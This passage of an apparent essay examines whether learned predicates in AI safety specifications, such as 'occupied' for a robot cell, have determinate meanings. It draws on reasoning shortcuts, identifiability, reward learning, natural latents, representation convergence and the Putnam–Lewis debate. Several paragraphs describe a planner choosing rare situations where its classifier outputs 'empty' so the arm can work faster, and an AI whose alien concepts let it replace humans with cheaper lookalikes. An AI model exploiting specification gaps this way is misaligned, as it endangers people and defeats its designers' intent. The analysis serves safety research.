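A network that reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 satisfies all four equations. The even digits have six readings that do, and so do the odd ones, which makes 36 readings in total, 35 of them wrong. (The paper's appendix gives 49 in total, apparently by mistake.) Annotating the digits 4 and 9 should settle the matter, because the equations then determine all the others. The networks' scores for recognising the digits, where 100 is perfect, were as follows:

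| Added to the labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Annotations for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Annotations and an entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Annotations, entropy term and reconstruction | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The *entropy term* encourages a network to use all the digits about equally often. It guarantees nothing on its own, but it made a large difference for two of the systems. With labels alone, all three systems scored between 85 and 99 on the sums while recognising almost no digits correctly. In the second row, training failed to find the correct reading even though, by the equations, no shortcuts remained. The count is therefore not a reliable guide to the result of training, because a theorem about the best possible network doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

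Combining tasks worked better. Marconato and colleagues trained the systems on the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Addition alone allows a network to read the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. All three systems scored zero on the concepts when trained only on addition. Multiplication rules this reading out, because 0 × 2 would become 1 × 1, which equals 1 instead of 0. When the systems learned both operations together, they scored between 98 and 100.

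The hardest test used 16,000 frames from real driving videos, with 21 concepts and rules for four possible actions. If every combination of concepts occurs, the number of readings that fit the labels for moving forward and stopping has almost 700 digits. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions but only 39.4 on the concepts. Adding concept annotations raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. A network trained on the annotations alone scored 60.3 on the concepts, so shortcuts can't explain all the remaining errors. For turning left, the annotations were poor.

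According to the survey, researchers have since tried four kinds of remedy on the driving data, including annotations, and none removed every shortcut. One of the four, by Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), gives the network a few typical examples of each concept and has it classify new images by their similarity to those examples. If images of the same concept form separate clusters inside the network, this reduces the number of shortcuts as much as full annotation does. But an image of a pedestrian half hidden by a bus may not belong to any clear cluster.

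Large pretrained models might also help, since they have seen many images with captions that name what is in them. Marconato and colleagues expect this to help in much the same way as annotation and training on many tasks. They add that studies from 2025 found that such models fail to recognise some basic visual concepts, and that nobody has yet extended the theory of shortcuts to these models.

### Hidden variables and interventions

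A question is *identifiable* from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single out one answer, up to harmless differences. In the exclusive-or example, the digits are not identifiable from the labels. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) credits Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) with showing that a network trained on images without labels cannot recover their hidden causes without further assumptions, even if those causes are independent of one another.

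A simple case shows why. Let $z_1$ be a technician's position along a line in the factory cell and $z_2$ a crate's position. Suppose the two are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

$$u = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The variables $u$ and $v$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Any program that draws the cell from $z_1$ and $z_2$ can draw the same images from $u$ and $v$, so no collection of images is evidence for one pair over the other. A rule that stops the arm when $z_1$ exceeds 1 protects the technician. The same rule applied to $u$ would let the arm move when the technician is at 1.2 and the crate is at −1, because $u$ is then about 0.14.

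Other differences matter less. If the network measures $z_1$ in inches instead of centimetres, or stores the two positions in the opposite order, an engineer can convert the units or rename the variables without losing anything. In identifiability theorems, such differences usually count as harmless.

*Interventions* can distinguish $z_1$ from $u$. Suppose a worker starts moving the crate around more widely, which raises the variance of $z_2$ from 1 to 4, while the technician's movements stay the same. The variances of $u$ and $v$ then both rise to 2.5, and $u$ and $v$ become correlated. Engineers who know that the worker changed only one variable can therefore reject $u$ and $v$, because both of them changed.

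Researchers have proved many results of this kind. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) gives an overview that includes one by Buchholz and colleagues (2023). That result allows almost any relation between the hidden variables and the images. It requires interventions that each change a single variable, though nobody has to know which one. It also assumes that the hidden variables influence one another linearly, with bell-curve noise.

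*Beyond identifiability* (2026) allows each intervention to change several variables, again without anyone knowing which. Under the paper's modelling assumptions, the data then determine the hidden variables and the causal links between them, apart from the variables' scale and order. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of variables. No method could improve on this rate, even with direct observation of the variables.

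The assumptions still have to be true of the factory. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* notes that earlier results often need interventions too restrictive to expect in practice, such as changing exactly one variable at a time. Even finding the right variables may not be enough. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a case in which two interventions identify both hidden variables, apart from scale and order, but the resulting causal model is not a valid model of those interventions.

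Recovering the variables "apart from order" still allows pedestrians and red lights to be swapped. The swap makes no mathematical difference, but it would make a specification's rule about pedestrians apply to red lights. Someone still has to inspect each variable the network has found and label it correctly. If the variables are already separate, this takes only a few annotated images, instead of annotations for every combination. For the two bits, a single image of a 0 marked "0" removes the last shortcut. If the network has merged pedestrians and red lights into one variable, however, renaming it can't separate them.

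### What behaviour reveals about a reward

Learned rewards raise a similar question. In *reward learning*, a system infers a reward that would explain what people do or which outcomes they prefer. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several rewards can fit such data equally well, even when the data is unlimited.

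*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) expresses this with a *behavioural model*, a function $f$ that takes a reward and returns the behaviour of a person who has it. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, we can't tell $R_1$ from $R_2$ by observing the behaviour.

Some of these differences never affect a decision. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a limited number of points to each state, and let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, be the factor by which each further step reduces the value of a reward. Replace the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by

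$$R'(s,s') = R(s,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a long run, the points gained on entering a state cancel those lost on leaving it, and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy under $R$ is still best under $R'$.

Other differences are dangerous. Suppose an operator earns 1 point for each part the arm makes, and never starts the arm while somebody is inside because the chance of an injury would be one in two. This behaviour fits an injury penalty of 10 points as well as it fits a penalty of 1,000. Suppose a machine that has learned the reward can then make one part at a 1 per cent risk of injury. With a penalty of 10, the action is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 points, so the machine takes it. With a penalty of 1,000, the action is worth 1 − 10 = −9 points, so the machine does not. Watching how the operator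 handles small risks would distinguish the two rewards.

More records don't always help. An operator who always takes the best action according to $R$ behaves exactly like one who always takes the worst action according to $-R$, so the records fit both explanations equally well. But a machine that maximised $-R$ would do the opposite of what the operator wants. To rule out $-R$, engineers have to assume something about how people's actions relate to their aims. They can very safely assume that people mostly try to get what they want, but that assumption doesn't come from the records.

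Skalse and colleagues propose comparing data sources and uses by the differences that don't affect them. A data source is good enough for a use if the use can ignore every difference the source leaves open. In the car example, labels of "stop" and "go" leave the swap open, which is fine for the ordinary rule but not for the ambulance.

### Data or logic?

Reasoning shortcuts are a problem for a purely empirical view. The ambulance's rules correctly describe how it should drive, its camera works, and nobody has tampered with anything. The driving labels are all correct, and an unlimited supply of them would leave all 26 shortcuts in place. A defender of the empirical view can correctly reply that one claim was still false, namely that Pedestrian holds exactly when there is a pedestrian, and that an engineer could discover this from a few dozen photographs. But the engineer would have to use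 her own knowledge of what "pedestrian" means, which the driving labels don't contain. The vault's two reporters likewise fitted every label, although "yes" meant something different for each.

Shortcuts also don't follow from the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to the car, which has only four combinations of hazards. Unlike the theorem's unintended models, shortcuts depend on the evidence, and better labels can remove them all. Replacing an exclusive-or label with a sum can be enough.

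A defender of the relocation view can point out that the theorems about shortcuts assume the engineers' list of concepts is the right one. Marconato and colleagues call the case where the true concepts differ from the list "open and so far unexplored". Suppose the list for the factory cell contains Person and Crate but nothing for a child inside a crate. Annotators then have to label that scene with one of the two words, and their choice settles what the predicate means there.

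The theorems also cover only the kinds of image that occur in training. A network could have no shortcuts and still miss the visitor in the grey coat, because every person in its training images wore an orange vest.

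## Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

Labels from footage full of orange vests don't determine what Occupied means, but the structure of the world may make learners more likely to arrive at some meanings than others. People move about in one piece, leave footprints, trigger pressure mats and show up on every camera, so predicting what happens in a factory requires a concept of a person. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the structure of the world leads a wide range of learners to roughly the same concepts. If this is right, most of the interpretations that logic allows are ones that hardly any learner would adopt.

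Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. Ten yes-or-no examples can separate at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ candidate meanings, whereas the factory's log left $2^{1{,}044{,}576}$ candidates for Occupied. So a child must begin with a short list of likely meanings, or at least a strong preference for some meanings. (David Lewis's reply to Putnam makes a related argument in philosophy.) But babies share a brain design, so their success doesn't show that a machine would start with the same list.

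### Two conditions for a shared concept

Wentworth and Lorell wanted a guarantee that one learner's concepts can be translated into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the observations with a *latent*, a variable that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

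- *Mediation*: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
- *Redundancy*: either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

A trick coin has either two heads or two tails, and we flip it twice. The type of coin is a natural latent because either flip is enough to identify it, and once we know it, the first flip gives no further information about the second.

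Bob may use a different latent, but Wentworth and Lorell assume that his also satisfies mediation. They prove that Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, mediation makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But redundancy makes them always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if neither varies. Each value of Bob's latent therefore corresponds to exactly one value of Alice's.

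The converse also holds. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must therefore satisfy the redundancy condition, meaning it is a function of $X_1$ alone and also a function of $X_2$ alone, if her guarantee is to cover every choice Bob might make.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't provide it. Bob might write 1 for the coin that Alice calls 0, just as a network can swap pedestrians and red lights. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still need to work out which words refer to which latents. Natural latents also don't always exist. Suppose two cameras watch the factory cell and a technician stands behind a pillar where only one of them can film her. Redundancy then fails for Occupied, and a mistake about whether the cell is occupied could kill her.

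### What approximation costs

Exact redundancy is rare outside trick coins, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows errors. They measure these in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single flip of a fair coin. If mediation holds to within $\epsilon_m$ bits and redundancy to within $\epsilon_r$ bits, then somebody who knows the mediating latent is uncertain about the redundant one by at most

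$$\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_r$$

In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, so $\epsilon_m = 0$. The majority result is almost redundant, because the two batches have different majorities less than 2 per cent of the time. Given the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about the first batch's majority averages 0.058 bits. The theorem then says that somebody who knows the bias is uncertain about that majority by at most about 0.12 bits. (The true figure is about 0.04, so the bound is safe but loose.)

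This translation works in only one direction. A coin's bias almost determines the majority, but knowing that most flips were heads leaves the bias uncertain, since 600 heads and 900 heads both count as a majority. Nearly all of the average uncertainty about the majority comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of a half, roughly 6 per cent of the total. For a perfectly fair coin, knowing the bias doesn't help at all in guessing the majority.

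Another weakness is the assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth considered what happens if their predictions agree only approximately. Suppose Alice thinks every bias is equally likely, while Bob gives her theory a probability of $2^{-50}$ and otherwise believes the coin is fair. Alice needs the bias to explain why the two batches resemble each other, but Bob expects no resemblance and needs practically no latent. Yet only 50 bits of evidence would bring Bob to even odds between the two theories, and a single batch with 700 heads would supply about 114.

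One commenter on the post doubted that two agents trained on realistic, somewhat different data would differ in this way. Another wasn't sure that concepts should survive small updates. That is a fair point about scientists, who should change their concepts when the evidence changes, but a safety rule has to keep its meaning while the system it applies to keeps learning.

### What trained networks share

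Besides proving theorems, researchers can compare existing networks. A network turns each image or text into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*, and similar items usually get similar lists. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learned from images and others from text. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*.

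Their main test used 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar images and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to the image's own. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. Stronger language models had more overlap with vision models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 with this method for one pair of models. That is about 1.4 shared neighbours out of ten on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

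Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) noticed that several similarity measures give unrelated networks higher scores if their representations have more dimensions. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, recalculated the best score many times, and counted only the similarity above what shuffling produced.

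Applying this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models reduced the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the pairs increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

Koepke and colleagues doubted that models agree in detail even on which items are neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 images, a car may have the same nearest neighbour in two models simply because there is no other car. Among millions, its nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make in the language model. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed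 stable as the collection grew if they counted the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten.

Part of that fall comes from scale, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues, because the ten nearest items in a larger collection are closer to the original, which makes it harder for two models to match on them. But on the same harder test, the overlap between pairs of vision models and between pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. So vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

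Better descriptions didn't remove the difference. Koepke and colleagues used another AI model to write captions of up to 500 words for a set of labelled photographs, then compared how vision and language models ranked all the similarities between items. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between vision models, and captions longer than about 250 words brought no further gain. Stronger language models didn't keep improving the match either. The earlier trend linking scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks to overlap with vision models predicted recent models' overlap less accurately than those models' own average would have.

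Researchers also dispute whether the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, connected all the items in each representation into a tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two trees shared. This overlap also survived the correction for chance and generally rose with the models' capacity, but it weakened when they required the linked items to be equally far apart in both representations. They concluded that models converge on which items are related across the whole collection, not just locally. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* found that about 88 per cent of the shared links in such trees connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so comparing trees mostly measures local agreement.

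Two representations can also be arranged differently and still be easy to translate into each other. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) tested this with two astronomical surveys that photographed the same objects at different depths and resolutions. It compared neighbour agreement before and after fitting a linear map from one representation to the other. Agreement rose more strongly with model size after fitting than before. Other researchers have translated between representations without training on matched pairs, but Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from restricted settings and don't carry over to ordinary images and text.

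A reliable translation would be enough for a safety specification. An engineer doesn't need an AI to store "person" the same way another network does, provided she can find where the AI stores it. But a translation fitted to ordinary galaxies or ordinary factory scenes has only been tested on similar ones.

### Concepts that depend on the thinker

A system might predict the factory perfectly without using human concepts. One that simulated every particle in the cell could calculate the readings from the mat and the cameras, and even what a technician will say, without having a variable for "technician". Real systems don't have enough computing power to do this, so they have to simplify, which is one reason to expect them to use concepts like ours. A more capable system might simplify in a different way.

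In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth identified this as his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher known for his pessimism. As Wentworth understands him, Yudkowsky expects a powerful AI's concepts to be fundamentally alien, at least where it matters. If so, Wentworth argues, people couldn't reliably give the AI their values or even an instruction. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would protect whatever fit its own concept of "human", and might replace us with something that fits equally well but needs fewer resources. Wentworth thinks a 99 per cent probability of doom would be reasonable if Yudkowsky were right about this. He puts the chance of that at about 10 to 20 per cent, and otherwise expects that most human concepts can be translated.

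In a reply that is evidently his own, Yudkowsky writes that he wouldn't be surprised if an AI had a recognisable concept of electrons, because electrons are part of the environment. He expects less agreement about concepts that concern possible actions, and least of all about *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own mind. For example, an AI that has no such thing as effort might not class problems as "easy to understand", but might instead sort them by which of seven methods work on them. He considers human values heavily reflective, along with *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

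Another commenter answered that human minds are part of the environment too, so an AI has to represent what people value in order to predict them, much as knowing the right answer helps a teacher predict students' mistakes. But someone replied that an AI could use the concept "easy for a human to understand" to predict humans without using it in its own thinking the way humans do. The commenter who had argued that an AI must represent human values also saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble them.

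Yudkowsky's distinction matters for specifications because their predicates vary in how much they depend on people. "Occupied", in the rule's intended sense, concerns bodies and a fence. "The technician has agreed to the risk" depends on human ideas of consent, and "the arm's plan is easy to check" depends on what human inspectors find easy. Evidence that networks learn similar concepts of cars and galaxies gives some reason to expect the same for "occupied", but very little for the other two predicates.

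Even if different learners arrived at the same concepts, training might still fail to robustly aim an AI at a concept it already has. Yudkowsky guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about this problem. Wentworth replied that he didn't expect ordinary training to solve it either, and that his hopes rested mostly on other methods.

### Concepts that are shared but too narrow

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what would happen if ants could make humans serve them. He assumes that the humans obey and that success means doing what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by ant-aligned humans.

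In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never develop a theory of disease, so when the ants begin dying in large numbers, they don't know what to do. In the second, they have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies. In the fifth, they study a fungus that is killing the ants, but may take only actions that ants could recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In the seventh, a council debates what the ants would want if they understood physics, and it sends some ants off at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that understood physics would no longer be the same ants.

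The humans in these stories know what ants mean by a bridge or a predator. This fits the theorem on natural latents, which allows Bob's latent to contain much more than Alice's. Every ant concept may translate exactly into human terms while "fungus" has no translation into ant terms, so an ant specification would have no predicate for the fungus that is killing them.

Conitzer doesn't claim to have covered every possible kind of alignment. He says the analogy might fail if AI doesn't end up so far ahead of us, or if people can learn anything that matters given enough time and help. He finds the second possibility more plausible but sees no grounds for confidence in it. He also allows that the more modest methods may suit less powerful systems, which could still be dangerous. Human concepts are easily adequate for a robot arm in a fenced cell, for example.

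### Agreement in states that nobody has sampled

If different learners converged on the same concepts, the engineers' work would be much easier. They could expect most capable networks to contain a variable for people, and could identify it with a few labelled images instead of ruling out a vast number of strange alternatives. The relocation view would then matter much less in practice, although the alternatives would still be logically possible.

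It would not show that two learners agree in the rare situations where a specification is most likely to fail. Suppose two networks disagree about Occupied in one situation in a million. Knowing one network's output then leaves at most about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the other's, far less than in Carol's example. A test on random situations could easily miss the disagreement, just as random games could miss the piece-counting rule in Aguilar Martín's experiments. But a planner has a reason to choose such a situation if the network in its specification outputs "empty" there and the arm can therefore work faster.

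Two learners can also agree and both be wrong. If the workers wear orange vests in the footage from both cameras, "a vest is in the cell" could satisfy mediation and redundancy as well as "somebody is in the cell" does. Two networks trained on this footage might both learn to represent the vest instead of the person, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake. Agreement between networks trained on different footage would be better evidence. Vision and language models learned from different kinds of data, but Koepke and colleagues note that much of it came from the same source, the internet.

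## Does grounding remove the indeterminacy or relocate it?

Two networks that both respond to orange vests agree with each other, but both would miss the visitor in the grey coat, so something besides agreement has to tie Occupied to the people in the cell. Grounding is meant to do this through sensors, causal links or training. On the relocation view, no such tie can settle what the word refers to. The best argument for this is Putnam's. In *Models and Reality*, he granted his opponents every observation that anybody could make, recorded without error, which is far more than any engineer will ever have.

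### Every observation correct

Putnam's construction starts from three things:

- a set $S$ of everything people can perceive with their own senses, including borderline cases
- a list of observation words, such as "red", "touches" and "push"
- a table, called OP, that correctly states which observation words apply to which members of $S$

The table contains what Putnam calls the *operational constraints*. He also imagines an ideal theory, the one that scientists would approach if they went on collecting evidence and reasoning well. It is consistent, it has a name for everything in $S$, and it implies every entry in the table. He then builds an interpretation of this theory as follows:

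1. The theory is consistent, so by Gödel's completeness theorem it has a model. The objects in the model could be anything, for instance whole numbers.
2. The theory names every observable thing, so the model has an object for each of them. If the number 17 plays the part of the technician, take it out and put the technician herself in its place. Do the same for every other observable thing, and adjust the predicates to match.
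3. The names of observable things now refer to those things. Because the theory implies the whole table, "red" applies to the observable things that are red and to no other observable things.
4. Everything else stays as it was in the original model. "Electron" applies to whatever played the part of electrons there, which may well have been numbers.

This interpretation makes the whole theory true and fits every observation, yet nothing in the construction requires "electron" to apply to electrons. If fitting the theory and the observations is enough to make an interpretation intended, then this one is intended, and the ideal theory is true on it whatever the world is like. Metaphysical realists believe that even an ideal theory might be false, and Putnam argued that they could no longer explain what that would mean.

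Putnam considers the objection that the table leaves out observations people could have made but didn't. He imagines a detector that reports once a minute whether a particle is in a small region around the detector's centre. If somebody had moved the detector by $r$ centimetres, it would have reported on a different region, and there are uncountably many values of $r$. He replies that nobody could know $r$ exactly, and that a model can fit all the facts about what would have happened to within a given margin. Once such facts are part of the theory, the word "would" also needs an interpretation, and the construction supplies one.

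So far, this is not a problem for the robot cell's specification. People can see the technician, the arm and the fence, so the words for them keep their usual meanings wherever someone could look. Only words for things people can't see, such as the electrons in the wiring, lose their fixed meanings.

### From sensations to signals

Putnam then narrowed what counts as observable, so that the table records only people's sensations. Cats and dogs are not sensations, so the same construction now gives "cat" and "dog" different meanings in different models. Yesterday's sensations aren't present to anyone today either, and Putnam concluded that one can "Skolemize" absolutely everything.

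Putnam made the same argument about computers. Cognitive scientists often describe the brain as a computer that calculates in an internal language, sometimes called "mentalese", and uses it to represent the outside world. Putnam objected that if the machine's understanding of this language consists entirely of its program for using it, then the program refers only to what is inside the computer. That leaves unexplained how its symbols come to apply to external things. If the explanation is the theory and the observations built into the machine, the same construction applies again.

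A robot controller is a simple machine of this kind. Here the boundary Putnam moved between observation and theory runs between the technician and the signal, though he didn't discuss safety sensors. An engineer standing at the fence can observe the technician. The controller has only the mat's readings, so for it "somebody is in the cell" is a theoretical claim, like a claim about electrons. A log that shows "empty" all day is consistent with both an empty cell and a busy one with a bridged mat. How much the observations leave open therefore depends on whether they are the engineer's or the controller's.

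The obvious reply is that the symbol refers to the technician because she causes the signal. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory", because the word "causes" also has many interpretations unless something has already attached it to one definite relation "with metaphysical glue".

PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* explains that Putnam took radical indeterminacy to be an absurd consequence of metaphysical realism, and so a reason to give up that view rather than to conclude that our words have no definite meaning. In his view, people understand a language by knowing how to check its sentences, and they don't need to choose an interpretation afterwards. An interpretation that swaps cats and dogs is unintended because we don't intend "cat" to refer to dogs.

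The procedures Putnam had in mind belong to a whole community and change over time, so in a factory they would include opening the gate and looking. A specification that defines Occupied by one fixed procedure allows no other check. If the mat's reading is the definition, the arm breaks no rule when somebody bridges the contacts and walks in. Putnam's solution therefore may not carry over to a specification, even for someone who uses his argument to support the relocation view.

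### A constraint that nobody has to state

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, found it incredible that our total theory could hardly be false, and set out to find the mistake in the argument. He agreed that the conclusion follows from one theory of reference, which he called *global descriptivism*. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders because "murder" and the other words in the description already have meanings. Global descriptivism introduces every word in the language at once, by saying that they refer to whatever makes our total theory true. Almost any world contains enough objects to make almost any consistent theory true under some assignment of referents, so our total theory would almost certainly come out true.

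Lewis says this takes no deep logic. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem adds little beyond the fact that any infinite number of objects is enough.

So Lewis concluded that something besides our theory must limit what our words refer to. Putnam answered that any constraint philosophers propose only adds another sentence to the theory. Lewis replied that this confuses a constraint $C$ with a description of it: "The constraint is that an intended interpretation must conform to *C* itself." Similarly, one can reinterpret the sentence "there is a fence here" as being about cherries, but the fence around the robot cell still stops anyone who walks into it.

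A sceptic can keep asking what gives Lewis's own words their meaning. Lewis admitted that whoever answers can't win, since every answer consists of more words the sceptic can question. But the answer may still be correct, and the constraint it describes may give its words definite meanings. *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism* (2019) reports from his letters that the philosopher Barry Taylor convinced him in 1989 that he hadn't refuted Putnam. Two years later Lewis wrote that he would happily settle for a draw, which left him free to keep thinking that an interpretation on which "cat" means cherries is wrong.

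Engineers can also leave the philosophical dispute unresolved. The mat's signal changes when somebody steps on it, however we interpret the word "causes". With enough changes elsewhere in the vocabulary, a reading on which "occupied" refers to boulders on Mars could make every sentence in the specification true. But no boulder on Mars has ever set off the mat. If the meaning of a signal depends at all on what produces it, that reading is ruled out, and so are nearly all of the readings that Putnam's construction supplies.

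### Eligible properties

Lewis preferred to rely less on causes than on an idea he credited to G. H. Merrill, that the world itself makes some things better candidates for reference than others. His example of a bad candidate was a single object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. The best candidates are basic physical properties such as mass and charge. Others are less *eligible* the longer the definition needed to reach them from the basic ones. Cats need a long definition, but a random collection of objects needs a far longer one. The correct interpretation is the one that best balances making our theory true and choosing eligible referents.

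This would rule out most of the $2^{1{,}044{,}576}$ meanings that the factory's log left open for Occupied, because almost all of them are arbitrary lists of situations. Lewis and the theory of natural latents both appeal to structure in the world, but natural latents are supposed to predict what learners will represent, while eligibility is supposed to determine what a word means even if a particular learner represents something else.

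It's less clear that eligibility picks the right meaning from the sensible candidates. "More than 20 kilograms is pressing on the mat" can be defined briefly in terms of mass and force, while a physical definition of "a living person is inside the fence" would be enormous, so eligibility alone would favor the first. Lewis could answer that the theory also has to come out true. The people who wrote the rule believe that whoever occupies the cell can talk, bleed and go home at five o'clock, and a 20-kilogram load does none of these things. That answer is good for the word as the rule's writers use it, but weaker for a classifier trained only on "occupied" and "empty", since nobody gave it any beliefs about bleeding or going home.

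In Lewis's view, engineers who say that they know what they mean by Occupied, and that the word gets its meaning from their thoughts, still need something to determine what those thoughts are about. He also thought it would be better to start from people's beliefs and desires than from their language, but he said that this would "relocate, rather than avoid, the problem". His solution for thoughts was the same preference for eligible properties.

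### Moderate indeterminacy

Eligibility may still leave a word with more than one candidate. Lewis calls this *moderate* indeterminacy if the candidates have much in common, as opposed to the *radical* kind, in which "cat" might mean cherries. He cites Hartry Field's example of the word "mass" as Newton's followers used it. Relativity distinguishes an object's rest mass from its relativistic mass, which grows with speed, and the older word fits both about equally well. The two are practically equal at the speed of a train, but at 87 per cent of the speed of light the relativistic mass is about twice the rest mass.

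Nobody before Einstein needed to choose, and none of Newton's experiments could have revealed a difference. A specification can be ambiguous in the same way, as the two readings of Occupied in the conveyor accident show.

Lewis thought moderate indeterminacy was undeniable but not very worrying, and said that a sensible realist won't demand perfect determinacy. For safety, however, moderate indeterminacy matters more than the radical kind he hoped to refute. Putnam's radical reinterpretations never change what the arm does, whereas two similar readings of a single word can imply different answers about whether it may move now. Refuting radical indeterminacy would therefore not remove the kind that can cause harm.

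### Our own words and a machine's

Van Fraassen (1997), in an article also called *Putnam's Paradox*, thought we need neither metaphysical glue nor eligible properties. Putnam invites his readers to assign parts of the world to words. If we can't describe those parts, we can't specify any of the unintended interpretations. If we can, we can also say which interpretations are wrong, because an interpretation of English that doesn't assign cats to "cat" is wrong.

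Van Fraassen argues that this looks circular only if we treat our own language as a foreign one. He calls the sentence *"cat" denotes cats* a *pragmatic tautology*. It could have been false, since English might have developed so that "cat" meant rats. But nobody who uses the word "cat" can coherently deny it, because anyone who worries that "cat" fails to denote some cats is already using the word to refer to those cats.

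What a word refers to is a real question for a speaker of another language. Van Fraassen imagines a Dutchman, Piet, who asks in Dutch whether the English word "cat" is a word for *katten*. Piet can find out by asking people and watching them. Anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language are worse off. Putnam's argument shows that they can't arrive at a unique translation, but van Fraassen says we hardly needed an argument to know that.

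He also rejected the question of how a language as a whole acquires its reference, which had led Lewis to eligible properties. In his view, if we can explain how each generation adds new words to those it already has, nothing remains to explain about the whole. That explanation would come from research on how people learn and use words and would need no metaphysics.

Van Fraassen was writing about human languages, but his distinction suits a specification well. When the engineers say that Occupied applies if somebody is in the cell, they are using their own words, and no logical theorem gives them a reason to doubt what they mean. The classifier's output "occupied" only looks like one of those words. It is a number that somebody labelled, and whether it is high when a person is in the cell is a question like Piet's. Engineers who have only a log of past outputs are as badly off as the anthropologists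 with their recordings, but if they can send someone into the cell and watch the output, they are in Piet's position and can make good progress on answering the question.

The empirical view is right about written definitions, because the people who use them can rely on their own language. For a learned predicate, the relocation view is right that an English label does not determine what the predicate refers to. But experiments can provide evidence on the remaining question, which they could not do for Putnam's.

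### Which link in the chain?

Experiments still have to distinguish between possible referents that usually occur together. When a technician walks into a cell with a camera, light from her reaches the lens, her picture travels along a cable to the classifier, and the classifier outputs "occupied". All of these events help cause the output, so why should it refer to the technician and not to the light on the lens?

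Putnam mentioned a version of this problem in passing. On Gareth Evans's causal theory, a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs that contain it. Textbooks may well be the dominant source of most people's beliefs about electrons, in which case the theory implies that "electron" refers to textbooks. Evans answered that only a certain kind of causal chain counts, but then someone has to specify which kind.

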